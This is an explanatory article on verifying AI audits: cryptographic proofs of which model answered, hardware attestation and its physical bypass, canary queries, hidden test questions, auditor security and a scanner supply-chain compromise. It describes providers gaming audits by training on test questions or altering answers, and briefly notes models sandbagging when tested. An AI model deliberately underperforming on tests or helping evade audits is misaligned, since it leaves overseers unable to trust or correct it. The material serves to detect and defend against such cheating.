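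The secrets stay hidden because other secrets would have produced the same messages. If the secrets had been 6 and 1, with random numbers 17 and 0, the company would have published the same 12 and 2 and sent the same 9 and 17. In this toy example, the company could cheat by switching to the second pair of secrets. With numbers hundreds of digits long, such alternatives still exist, but the company has no practical way to find them.

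A language model has billions of weights, and some of its steps are more complicated than adding and multiplying. Real systems use lookup tables for those steps, and the checker tests the calculation at random points instead of redoing it. The proof guarantees only which model gave the answer, so the audit in step 2 can still mislead if the company saw the test data before it committed to a model, as the title of Luck and colleagues' paper suggests.

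### What proofs cost now

Until recently, proofs for large models were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates, so proving a 2,000-token answer would have taken more than 18 days.

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a GPU commonly used for AI. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The provider also needs 39 minutes to commit to the model, and that commitment covers about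 16 million requests. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as standard software takes to process the same text. Solberg's system, Sable, needs 41 to 50 times as much as running its 32-billion-parameter model. It proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and roughly 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

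The hospital would need proofs for only a random sample of answers, chosen after it has received them. If the provider substituted another model on 10% of requests, a sample of 44 answers would have a 99% chance of including at least one substituted answer. Proving one answer in every 1,000 would add only about 7 to 9% to the provider's GPU time, measured the same way as FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times.

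The mismatch between the model in the proof and the model in use is therefore a bigger obstacle than the cost. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. FlashProve and Sable need exact arithmetic, so they prove the answers of a whole-number version of the model. Anthropic compared 192 replies from an ordinary version of its test model with the whole-number version, and none matched the whole-number version's top-ranked token at every position (Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*). An honest provider that kept serving the ordinary version would therefore fail exact checks.

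The provider could serve the whole-number version to everyone, as Solberg proposes, but that version behaves slightly differently. For two of the models he tested, it scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on a general knowledge test and a maths test. But for one of those models, the whole-number version began 527 of its 1,319 maths answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. An auditor would need to test the whole-number version itself, because its answers can differ from the original's even when its scores are close.

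FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a coding assistant, and it doesn't cover replies in which the model picks words partly at random, as most chatbots do. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its mathematically verified protocol and the code that runs all match. The project is unmaintained, and Anthropic has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services.

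Song tries to remove the mismatch by proving random samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song's design also covers filters that run as separate models only if the provider commits to them too. Otherwise, the provider could switch off filters that a certificate of resistance to cyber misuse may depend on heavily, and every proof about the main model would still pass.

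### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. It encrypts the memory of the program inside it, so that other software on the machine can't read or change it. The chip also hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer can compare the hash in this signed statement, called an attestation, with the one on the audit certificate. Attestation requires far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and doesn't require changing the model's normal arithmetic.

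*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit itself inside a protected area of the hardware. The provider loads its model into this area, and the auditor loads the test questions and the scoring program. Neither side has to show the other what it loaded. The hardware runs the tests and signs the results, which go into a public registry. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one in the registry. A prototype ran typical audit tests on Meta's Llama 3.1.

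*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several statistical methods, then also suggested trusted execution environments as a way to prove which model is running. Six months later, in October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat these environments with less than $1,000 of equipment, most of it available second-hand. An earlier estimate put the cost of this kind of attack at around $170,000.

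Researchers extracted the secret attestation keys from an Intel server that had passed Intel's checks as fully trusted and up to date. With those keys, they could sign false attestations for programs running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI software outside the protected area, by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer checking that attestation would have seen nothing wrong. AMD's latest server chips were vulnerable to a related attack.

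Intel and AMD replied that attacks like this are out of scope. They design these chips for data centres and rely on the operators to keep intruders away from the machines. That is a reasonable answer for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers. The cloud company has little reason to attack its own customers, and remote hackers have no physical access to its machines.

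In an AI audit, however, the provider being audited often owns the machine. The chip makers' assumption then amounts to trusting the provider, which the attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. An equipment cost of $1,000 is a small expense for a company that could lose a large contract by failing the audit. The hardware would not reveal the fraud, though the provider's staff would still have to keep it secret.

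Moving the machine to the auditor's office would let the auditor use a similar attack to steal the weights. A better option is a data centre run by a company with no stake in the result and fitted with seals and cameras that both sides can inspect. This is practical for a three-week audit on a few machines, but much harder for a public service that runs on thousands of machines for months.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users check where a chip is, or accept attestations only from listed chips in places known to be secure. Intel has indicated that it can't fix its current processors with an update, so these checks will matter as long as those processors are in use. But a list helps only if the provider has no physical access to the chips on it. Song adds that attestation limits the scheme to particular GPUs, excluding some other chips that run AI models, such as Google's TPUs.

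Attestation can still reveal many lesser problems, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version by mistake or a remote intruder replacing the model. A relying party should treat attestation as evidence against errors and outside attacks, and ask who had physical access before treating it as evidence against fraud by the provider.

### Comparing the answers

The last method needs no cooperation from the provider's servers. The auditor sends questions to the public service and compares the answers with those of the audited model. The answers will differ even if the provider is honest, because models usually choose words partly at random and settings such as the system prompt affect style.

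*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest change of settings tends to make the whole batch more or less surprising, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual under any setting. In tests on real services, the method wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider substituted another model on 10% of requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 test setups.

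That is good enough to start an investigation but not to withdraw a certificate. At the highest false-alarm rate, an honest provider tested every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the auditor acted only after two alarms in a row, the chance that any given pair of tests wrongly triggered action would fall to about 0.5%, but the chance of catching a real 10% substitution with a pair could drop to 48%. (These figures assume that the tests are independent.)

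Comparison also works poorly when a change affects only a few kinds of question. A provider could retrain the assistant to help with one type of cyberattack and leave its other answers almost unchanged. If the auditor's questions don't cover that attack, the two models will look the same.

An auditor who keeps a copy of the weights can run a stricter check. The provider stores a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer, and the auditor reruns some of the requests and compares the results with the stored fingerprints. *TOPLOC* reports that this method caught every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms, and needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. But the auditor has to see the customers' requests, and a thief who broke into the auditor's systems could steal the weights.

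For the hospital's certificate, the most practical combination today is a signed list of hashes, regular statistical comparisons from accounts that the provider can't identify, and, if the auditor has the weights, reruns of a random sample of requests. Attestation adds real protection against fraud if an independent company controls the machines. Proofs would be stronger than any of these, but providers would first have to be willing to serve a version that a proof can cover.

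### Which updates should end a certificate

All four methods can show that something has changed, but someone still has to decide which changes matter. If every change ended the certificate, a provider that updated its assistant every two weeks could never hold a valid one, because the audit takes three weeks. If the provider decided which changes were minor, it could keep the certificate after almost any change.

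A sensible rule is to ask whether the change could raise the chance of the harm the auditor tested for. For the hospital's certificate of resistance to cyber misuse, this rule would give roughly the following results.

| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| New weights, including any further training | Ends |
| A new tool, or wider permissions for an existing one | Ends |
| A filter loosened or switched off | Ends |
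| Some requests now go to a model the auditor didn't test | Ends |
| A different number format for the same weights | Suspended until the auditor repeats the main tests |
| A new system prompt, or new settings for how the model chooses words or how long it reasons | Suspended until the auditor repeats the main tests |
| A filter tightened | Continues, but the provider tells the auditor, who tests it soon afterwards |
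| New servers, prices or page design, with no change to the model's answers | Continues |

Further training ends the certificate even if the provider calls it small, because nobody can predict from the size of a change in the weights how the model will behave. Adding a tool can be just as serious, because an assistant that could only suggest code becomes much more dangerous if it can run that code on other people's computers.

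Changing the number format alone altered the style of hundreds of answers in Solberg's tests, and a model's refusals may be at least as sensitive. The format is easy to overlook because providers often treat it as an engineering detail.

The rule is more lenient for tightened filters because the provider should be able to block a newly discovered attack the same day, without waiting for permission. The auditor still has to check the result, since a filter that blocks one attack can let another through. The rule would need to change for other certificates. If the hospital's certificate covered the accuracy of medical answers, a stricter filter could block correct ones, so the auditor should repeat the tests before letting the certificate continue.

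Repeat tests can also miss small changes that add up. Suppose the assistant helps attackers 3% of the time when it passes the full audit, and each new system prompt raises that rate by half a percentage point. A test of 100 attempts can't reliably detect any single increase, but after ten updates the rate is 8%. The auditor should therefore compare each version with the one that passed the full audit, rather than the previous one, and require a new full audit after a set number of changes or a fixed period.

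The hospital can avoid some of this through its contract. It can require the provider to keep version 4.2 running until 4.3 has its own certificate, and to give notice of every change on the list. The provider would then have to run two versions for a while, which costs money and may delay improvements that the hospital wants. But the hospital would know which version it should be getting, and the auditor would know which one to check for.

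## Testing when the provider may tamper with the results

In 2024, Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram, to find out how many scam ads were running on the two platforms. According to internal documents in Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scams. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and for four days in a row they found none. A prominent legislator said fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the rule Meta feared, which would have forced it to verify every advertiser's identity.

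Meta later used the method in other countries, with lists of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that each new search made its systems recheck the ads in the results. A regulator's search could lead to the removal of the evidence the regulator was looking for.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this wasn't misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. A deleted ad can't defraud anyone, but the regulators could still overestimate the improvement. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and 1,000 match the regulators' keywords. Deleting those 1,000 reduces the number of scam ads by 10%, but the regulators' searches then find none. Stone also cited a 50% fall in users' reports of scams over the past year. That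 is better evidence, because users don't find ads through the regulators' keywords, although the figure is Meta's own. The story was first published on December 31, 2025, and is included with the prize-winning work in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

An AI provider is better placed to tamper with results than Meta was, because every question in an ordinary audit passes through its servers. It can train the model on the auditor's questions before the test or change the answers during it, and the auditor needs a different defence against each.

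### Training the model on the auditor's questions

Luck and colleagues tested what a provider can do if it sees the audit data before it commits to a model. They trained decision trees, simple models that make predictions through a series of comparisons, on six public datasets. One model scored above 99% on the auditor's data and below 30% on new data from the same source. An insurer could use such a model to refuse valid claims and still pass an audit of its accuracy.

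Fairness audits were just as easy to pass. On three datasets, the models treated men and women almost identically in the audit, but on new data their decisions depended almost entirely on sex. The provider needed only a small fraction of the audit data for both kinds of cheating.

A valid zero-knowledge proof did not help, because it showed only that the committed model had scored above 99% on those questions, which was true. The auditor wanted to know how the model would treat people outside that set of data. Proving that the company had trained the model correctly would not have helped either, since the company had followed the normal training procedure on data it had prepared for the purpose. Two standard statistical tests also regularly failed to find a difference between the prepared data and the auditor's.

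Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes for cryptographic audits and found that six were at least partly open to this kind of cheating. Three were plainly vulnerable. The other three did not specify when the provider sees the test data, but their designers suggested using public datasets, which a provider could study in advance. Of the three schemes not found vulnerable, one makes the provider commit to its model before it sees the test data, and two keep checking the model on customers' own queries.

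The strongest results are for decision trees, and the evidence for neural networks, which include language models, is still preliminary. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the type of model. For example, a provider that has an auditor's list of 100 cyberattack questions can train its assistant to refuse those 100.

### Committing first and choosing the questions afterwards

The provider first commits to its model, and the auditor then draws fresh test data that was not used to build it. This prevents the provider from adapting the model to the test, because a changed model would not match the commitment.

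Luck and colleagues also calculated how much data this takes. Suppose the certificate requires a model to be wrong at most 5% of the time. With 10,000 fresh examples, the auditor passes any model that gets up to 7% of them wrong, to allow for chance. A model that meets the 5% requirement then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and a model with a true error rate above 9% has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. A model with a true error rate between 5% and 9% could pass or fail. Narrowing that range to between 5% and 7% takes 40,000 examples.

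These figures hold for any error rate, though an auditor looking for rare failures needs fewer examples. The error rates calculated earlier show that the hospital's test of 100 attempts is far too small for this level of confidence.

Auditors usually have to reveal their test data during an audit and can't safely reuse it, so they need fresh data each time, which takes a lot of work to produce. If an expert needs ten minutes to write a good cyberattack question, 10,000 questions would take one person most of a working year. A computer can generate variations on a few hundred questions with much less work, but the variations resemble one another and reveal less about the model. Luck and colleagues suggest either using cryptographic methods that keep the questions hidden even during the test or running continuous checks on real customers' queries.

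The guarantee also covers only average behaviour on the kind of data the auditor sampled. That suits a model that processes a steady stream of similar insurance claims, but it is less suited to testing for cyber misuse, because an intruder will keep rewording a request until something works. Some assertions can't be tested this way at all, such as a provider's assertion that it protected people's privacy when it trained the model.

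### Changing the answers during the test

A provider that has committed to a model can still change the model's answers before they reach the auditor, unless it has to prove where each one came from. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated how few answers the provider would need to change.

The fairness gap is the difference between the rates at which two groups get a favourable decision. If a bank's model approves 55% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.10. The model passes if the gap is no larger than an agreed tolerance.

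Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and in the model's real answers the men's approval rate exceeds the women's by 0.01 more than the tolerance. Changing one man's answer moves the men's approval rate by 1/200, so if the bank changes two men's approvals to refusals, the gap falls by 0.01 and the model passes. If one group made up only 10% of the applications, changing a single answer in that group would be enough.

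An auditor can try to catch this with canary queries, which are questions to which it already knows the model's real answer. It can learn those answers by putting the same questions to the public service from an ordinary account. If the answer in the audit is different, the provider has probably changed it. The chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where n is the number of questions, m is the number of changed answers, k is the number of canaries, and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. The fraction m/n is the chance that any one canary is among the changed answers. Multiplying it by q allows for canaries that the provider recognises and leaves alone. The bracket is then the chance that one canary reveals nothing, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that none of them does.

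In the example, the provider changes 2 of 400 answers. If q is 0.8, each canary has a 0.8 × 2/400 = 0.4% chance of exposing the tampering, and five canaries together have a 2% chance. A 90% chance of exposing it would take 575 canaries, more than the number of questions in the audit. Canaries work better when the provider changes more answers. To hide a gap of 0.10, the provider would have to change 20 answers, and 57 canaries would have a 90% chance of exposing that.

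### Hiding the test among other questions

Godinot and colleagues propose to stop the provider from learning which questions count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions, say 2,000.
2. The provider answers all 2,000 and commits to its answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks 400 of the questions at random, adds its canaries, and retrieves those answers without revealing which ones it is retrieving.
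4. The auditor calculates the gap from the answers it has retrieved and checks the canaries.

Step 3 uses a technique called private information retrieval. To fetch the third of four answers, the auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0, each encrypted. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer and adds the results. If the answers are 1, 0, 1, 1, the sum is 0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1, which is the third answer. The encryption lets the provider multiply and add the numbers without being able to read them. Only the auditor can decrypt the sum.

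Retrieval took only about a thousandth of a second per query in tests with a 128 KiB database, which is far larger than 2,000 yes-or-no answers require, and 3.6 seconds with an 8 GiB database. Unlike current proofs for language models, the method doesn't require a special version of the model. Its main drawback is that the provider has to answer 2,000 questions instead of 400.

### How much the hiding helps

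Since the provider doesn't know which 400 answers the auditor will retrieve, it has to reduce the gap across all 2,000. It also needs a safety margin, because the auditor might happen to draw an unfavourable sample. Godinot and colleagues prove that, to pass with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to change this many answers:

(excess gap + √(2 ln(4/δ) / a)) × b

Here a is the size of the smaller group in the audit, and b is that group's size among the candidates. For a 95% chance of passing, δ is 0.05. With a = 200 and b = 1,000, the square root is about 0.209, so the provider changes (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or 220 answers after rounding up. Five canaries would detect these changes 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit.

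Most of this improvement depends on the provider being more cautious than necessary. The theorem gives a number of changes that is certain to be enough, which can be much higher than the minimum. It also works only if the tolerance is above about 0.21, because the provider has to bring the gap to 0.209 below the tolerance and a gap can't be negative. A tolerance that wide would let a bank approve 60% of men and 40% of women.

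The table shows the provider's options if the tolerance is 0.25 and the model's real gap is 0.26. The chances of passing in the last three rows are rough estimates from the normal approximation.

| Audit | Answers changed | Chance of passing | Chance that five canaries catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider knows the 400 questions | 2 of 400 | Certain | 2% |
| 400 hidden among 2,000 | 220 of 2,000 | At least 95% | 37% |
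| 400 hidden among 2,000 | About 80 of 2,000 | About 95% | 15% |
| 400 hidden among 2,000 | 10 of 2,000 | About 50% | 2% |
| 400 hidden among 2,000 | None | About 40% | None |

A provider that wants a 95% chance of passing needs to change only about 80 answers, which cuts the chance of catching it from 37% to 15%. A provider that accepts a 50% chance of passing changes 10. That is five times as many as in the ordinary audit, but this audit also has five times as many questions, so the share of changed answers is still 0.5% and the canaries are no more likely to detect the tampering. A larger candidate set wouldn't change this.

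Hiding the questions still helps, because it makes a small amount of cheating much less effective. If the provider knows the 400 questions, it can turn a certain fail into a certain pass by changing two answers. If it doesn't know them, changing 10 answers raises its chance of passing only from about 40% to 50%. To raise that chance much further, it has to change enough answers to run a real risk of being caught.

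How many answers the provider changes will also depend on what happens after a failure. If it can quietly retake the audit with new questions, two attempts with a 50% chance each give it a 75% chance of passing at least once. If the auditor publishes every failure, the provider has a reason to change more answers and aim for a 95% chance of passing. A scheme that hides its questions should therefore limit retakes and record all of them on the certificate.

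The last row also shows that a model that breaks the limit by 0.01 passes about 40% of the time without any cheating, because 400 questions are too few to measure so small a difference. A stricter tolerance doesn't solve this, because fair models would fail too. With a tolerance of 0.05, a perfectly fair model that approved about half of each group would fail about a quarter of the time. A larger sample would make the test more accurate, but it would also make cheating harder to catch, because results would vary less by chance and the provider could leave a smaller margin.

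### Results on real data

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three real datasets. One covers credit card customers who might default, COMPAS covers criminal defendants who might reoffend, and HateDay contains Twitter posts that might be hate speech. In each case, the candidate set was twice the size of the audit, and they assumed the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. They calculated the chances of detection from the formula above and did not stage any cheating. The last two columns give the chance that 50 canaries would catch the provider.

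| Data and groups compared | Real gap | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden questions | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 0.044 | 27 of 6,750 | 107 of 13,500 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.009 | 14 of 6,750 | 56 of 13,500 | 8% | 15% |
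| Credit cards, age | 0.027 | 34 of 6,750 | 134 of 13,500 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions raises the chance of detection in every row, often nearly doubling it, but the increase also depends on how cautious the provider is. In all seven rows the theorem's safety margin is larger than the tolerance, so the provider can't reach the theorem's target. For the hidden audit, the table therefore assumes that the provider changes enough answers to remove the whole gap. In the ordinary audit the provider removes only half of the gap, so the share of changed answers doubles when the questions are hidden. If the provider removed only half in the hidden audit too, the canaries would be no more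 likely to detect tampering than in the ordinary audit, but the provider would pass at most about half the time.

The number of canaries matters more than hiding the questions. For race in the COMPAS data, an ordinary audit with five canaries has an 11% chance of detection. Hiding the questions raises that to 21%, while using 50 canaries instead raises it to 68%.

The HateDay result shows that small groups make cheating easier. The smaller language group makes up only 8% of the candidates, so changing seven of the 18,225 answers hides half of the gap, and even 50 canaries almost never reveal the changes. Godinot and colleagues recommend drawing similar numbers from each group, which forces the provider to change more answers.

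### Combining the two defences

In the hidden test, the provider sees all 2,000 candidates before answering them, and Godinot and colleagues even let the provider propose the candidates. It could therefore train its model on them, as in the experiments on known test data, and would not have to change any answers. If it also sold that model to the public, every canary would match.

The auditor should therefore reveal the candidates only after the provider has committed to its model. The auditor still needs to check that the answers came from that model, either with a proof or by rerunning some of the questions on its own copy. If every answer came with a proof, the provider could not change any of them, and the auditor would not need to hide the questions. Hiding them is most useful while proofs for large models remain impractical.

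Godinot and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which the model works directly on encrypted questions, so the provider never sees them. They consider it too slow for now, and it often requires changes to the model.

A set of answers fixed in advance works well for models that make one decision per question. It works less well for the hospital's assistant, because a tester trying to get help with a cyberattack usually needs to respond to what the assistant has just said. The auditor could use hidden questions for the routine part of the test, but would need another defence for long conversations.

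### Choosing canaries for an AI assistant

The detection formula treats every canary as equally likely to be among the changed answers. An auditor can often improve the chance of detection by predicting which answers the provider would want to change.

Suppose the hospital's assistant gives an attacker usable help in 8 of 100 attempts, and the limit is 5. To pass, the provider has to turn three of the eight harmful answers into refusals. It has no reason to change the other 92, so canaries among them would not catch it. But the auditor may already know two of the eight, because the public version of the assistant gave harmful answers to the same questions the week before. If the provider picks three of the eight at random, there is a 64% chance that it will change at least one of those two. The auditor would need about 29 canaries chosen at random from all 100 attempts to have the same chance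 of catching it.

A changed answer does not prove cheating, though, because the same assistant may by chance help with a question once and refuse it the next time. If it normally helps 60% of the time, a single refusal is weak evidence, but ten refusals in ten attempts would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 audits. The auditor should therefore repeat each canary several times, both in the audit and through the public service. The auditor should also run the canaries through the public service again on the day of the audit, because the provider may have honestly fixed the problem since the earlier test.

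The provider may also notice the canaries. A new account that asks ten times how to break into a hospital network looks suspicious, and a responsible provider might close it. The audit contract can allow the auditor to spread its questions over several undisclosed accounts and mix them with ordinary work. If the provider refuses such a clause, the auditor has to rely on answers it cannot check.

### Letting the auditor run the model

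The auditor needs canaries and hidden questions because the test runs on the provider's servers. If the auditor ran the model on its own machines, or at the kind of neutral data centre described earlier, the provider could not recognise the questions or change the answers, and the auditor could ask as many follow-up questions as it liked. The auditor would still have to protect the weights from theft and write fresh questions after the provider committed to the model, because a model trained on leaked questions will pass the test on any machine.

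Deeper access also helps auditors detect sandbagging, since a model's answers alone may not show whether it lacks a dangerous ability or is holding back when tested. Auditors who can also read the model's intermediate reasoning, examine its internal calculations or retrain a copy have more ways to find out, although none is certain to work.

Relying parties rarely see any of this, so the certificate should describe how the auditor guarded against tampering. The most useful details for the hospital would be whether the provider committed to the model before the auditor chose the questions, who ran the model, how many canaries the auditor used, and how many came back changed.

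## Protecting the auditor's own systems

Hiding the test questions and having the provider commit to a model prevent cheating only if the auditor's own computers are secure. An intruder could read the questions early or change the score after the test. The hospital's auditor may be a firm of twenty people, but it holds information that a provider, a competitor or a foreign government would want.

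| What the auditor holds | What an intruder gains | Main safeguard | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for querying the model, sometimes with its filters off | A model that helps with attacks | Logins that need a physical key and expire when the audit ends | Very little |
| Model weights and internal documents | A copy of the model that nobody can take back | Auditors study them on site and take nothing away | Travel and slower work |
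| Secret test questions | A way to train any model to pass | An offline machine until the provider has committed to its model | Some inconvenience |
| Scoring software | Control over the result of every audit that uses it | A separate scoring machine that runs only versions with an approved hash | Slower updates |
| Draft findings | Attacks that the provider hasn't blocked yet, and a chance to soften the verdict | Access only for staff on that audit, and a second person who checks the final text against the results | Staff time |
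| The key that signs certificates | Certificates for systems that nobody tested | A key split between several people | A short delay for each certificate |

The auditor can cancel a stolen password in minutes and write new questions in weeks, but nobody can recall stolen weights. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors combined with weak protection.

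Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some of the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the provider's site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A thief who broke into the auditor's office would then find no weights. But the provider could tamper with a test run on its own site, so the neutral data centre described earlier is safer, though it costs more.

The theft of test questions is harder to notice than the theft of a laptop, because the thief can copy the questions and leave the originals in place. To detect leaks, the auditor can split its questions at random into two sets, storing one as usual and the other on a machine that has never been online. If each set has 300 questions and the assistant gives harmful help on 1% of the ordinary set but 9% of the offline set, the ordinary set has probably leaked.

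### Splitting the signing key

The intruder at DigiNotar could sign certificates because staff had left some keys active. An AI auditor might sign only a few certificates a month, so people could approve each one.

In the toy signature scheme described earlier, the auditor's secret number is 7, and a certificate with the hash 4 gets the signature 16. The auditor can split the 7 into three pieces, 1, 2 and 4, which add up to it. The director gets 1 and 2, the head of testing gets 2 and 4, and an outside lawyer gets 4 and 1. Any two of them together have all three pieces, but none has all three alone.

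Suppose the director and the head of testing sign the certificate:

1. The director adds her two pieces to get 3, raises the hash to that power (4³ = 64), divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31.
2. The head of testing uses the piece that the director lacks, which is 4. He raises the hash to that power (4⁴ = 256) and gets the remainder 25.
3. They multiply the two results (31 × 25 = 775), divide by 33 and get the remainder 16.

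This is the signature that the whole key would have produced, so the hospital checks it in the usual way. Nobody had to put the 7 back together on a computer where an intruder could copy it. In this toy version, a thief with two pieces could guess the third, but with real keys the missing piece has hundreds of digits, too many to guess.

If each person independently has a 2% chance a year of having their pieces stolen, the chance that thieves get enough to sign is about 0.12% a year, compared with 2% for a single key. The auditor can also keep signing if one person loses their pieces in a fire. These benefits mostly disappear if all three people store their pieces on the same office network, which is a good reason for one of the three to be an outsider.

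Splitting the key doesn't help if the signers approve whatever appears on their screens. Each signer should open the certificate on their own computer and compare the version, model hash and verdict with the audit file. Two dishonest signers could still issue a false certificate together. Requiring all three would prevent that, but then one lost share would stop the auditor from signing anything.

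### Deeper access and a larger target

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank. The taskforce drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies and testing firms, and Google supported the project. The report covers outside testing of closed models, whose weights are not public. It uses three access levels, which describe what the auditor can see and do rather than how much confidence the audit gives:

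- AL1, or black-box access, lets the auditor question the model and read its answers and some basic documentation.
- AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The auditor may also be able to train the model further on its own examples.
- AL3, or white-box access, covers the weights, the training data, design documents and the company's own test results.

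Deeper access gives better findings. With black-box access, the hospital's auditor can try only a limited number of questions and may misjudge why the assistant answered as it did. With grey-box access, the auditor could train a copy of the assistant on examples of helping with hacking and see whether the copy shows an ability that the original had refused to show. With white-box access, the auditor could also check whether the training data included such examples.

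Each added kind of access also gives an intruder more to steal or alter. The taskforce rated every pairing of eight kinds of access with eight dangers. A high rating means that the access is a main route for the attack and that the attack would be much harder without it.

| Kind of access | Level | Dangers rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | AL1–2 | Bypassing the model's safety controls |
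| Reading the model's internals | AL2–3 | Theft of the model; accidental leaks |
| Changing the model's internals | AL2–3 | Tampering with the model; bypassing its safety controls; use in real attacks; access that outlasts the audit |
| System prompts and settings | AL1–2 | None |
| Training data | AL2–3 | Rebuilding a similar model; accidental leaks |
| Test data and results | AL1–2 | Accidental leaks |
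| Tools and connected systems | AL1–2 | Access that outlasts the audit |
| The computers that run the model | AL2–3 | Stolen logins; access that outlasts the audit |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the dangers are still theoretical. The table is most useful for showing that access level is a poor guide to risk. Changing the model has four high ratings, more than any other kind of access, yet training it further counts as only AL2. If a scheme set its security rules by level, an auditor that trains a model further would be required to have no more protection than one that only reads word probabilities. Setting the rules by kind of access would be safer.

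For each danger, the report lists technical measures, procedures and contract terms. To guard against theft, the provider keeps the weights in protected hardware from which they cannot be exported, both sides log and review the sessions, and the contract requires that data be destroyed. To guard against stolen logins, the report recommends using hardware security keys and assessing the auditor's security before it gets any access. Accounts should expire automatically, and someone should check for dormant ones.

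The provider reviews the pattern of the auditor's queries to stop anyone from rebuilding the model. Doing this during the test undermines the defences against a cheating provider, because the provider can see the secret questions and learn which accounts belong to the auditor. An outside reviewer could read the logs instead, or the provider could wait until the test is over to review them.

The framework also concentrates on what the provider could lose, and its eight dangers don't include someone altering the auditor's findings. The report makes the provider responsible for all the technical measures and assigns none to the auditor alone, so an auditor could satisfy the whole list and still leave its scoring machine open to intruders.

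When the report came out in May 2026, no shared international standard existed for giving outsiders access to these models. Hurel and colleagues want the industry to agree on a common vocabulary and on how to grant, monitor and withdraw access. They also want it to revise the ratings as real audits produce evidence.

### The scanner that stole passwords

Auditors also rely on software that other people write. Trivy is a free scanner that programmers use to look for known security flaws. In March 2026, attackers took over its publishing system and used the scanner to steal passwords from people who ran it.

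The attack began in late February, according to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy. The attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's automated build system to steal an access token, which works like a password for programs. The security firm BoostSecurity found that at least 33 automated processes used the same token. Trivy's team disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but did not cancel all the old ones at once. The replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with a token that still worked could have read the new credentials, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

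On March 19, the attacker published a malicious version of the scanner. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on an add-on that runs Trivy automatically, so people who had used the same version for years received different code. Roughly the first half of the altered file's 204 lines stole passwords and keys, and the second half ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

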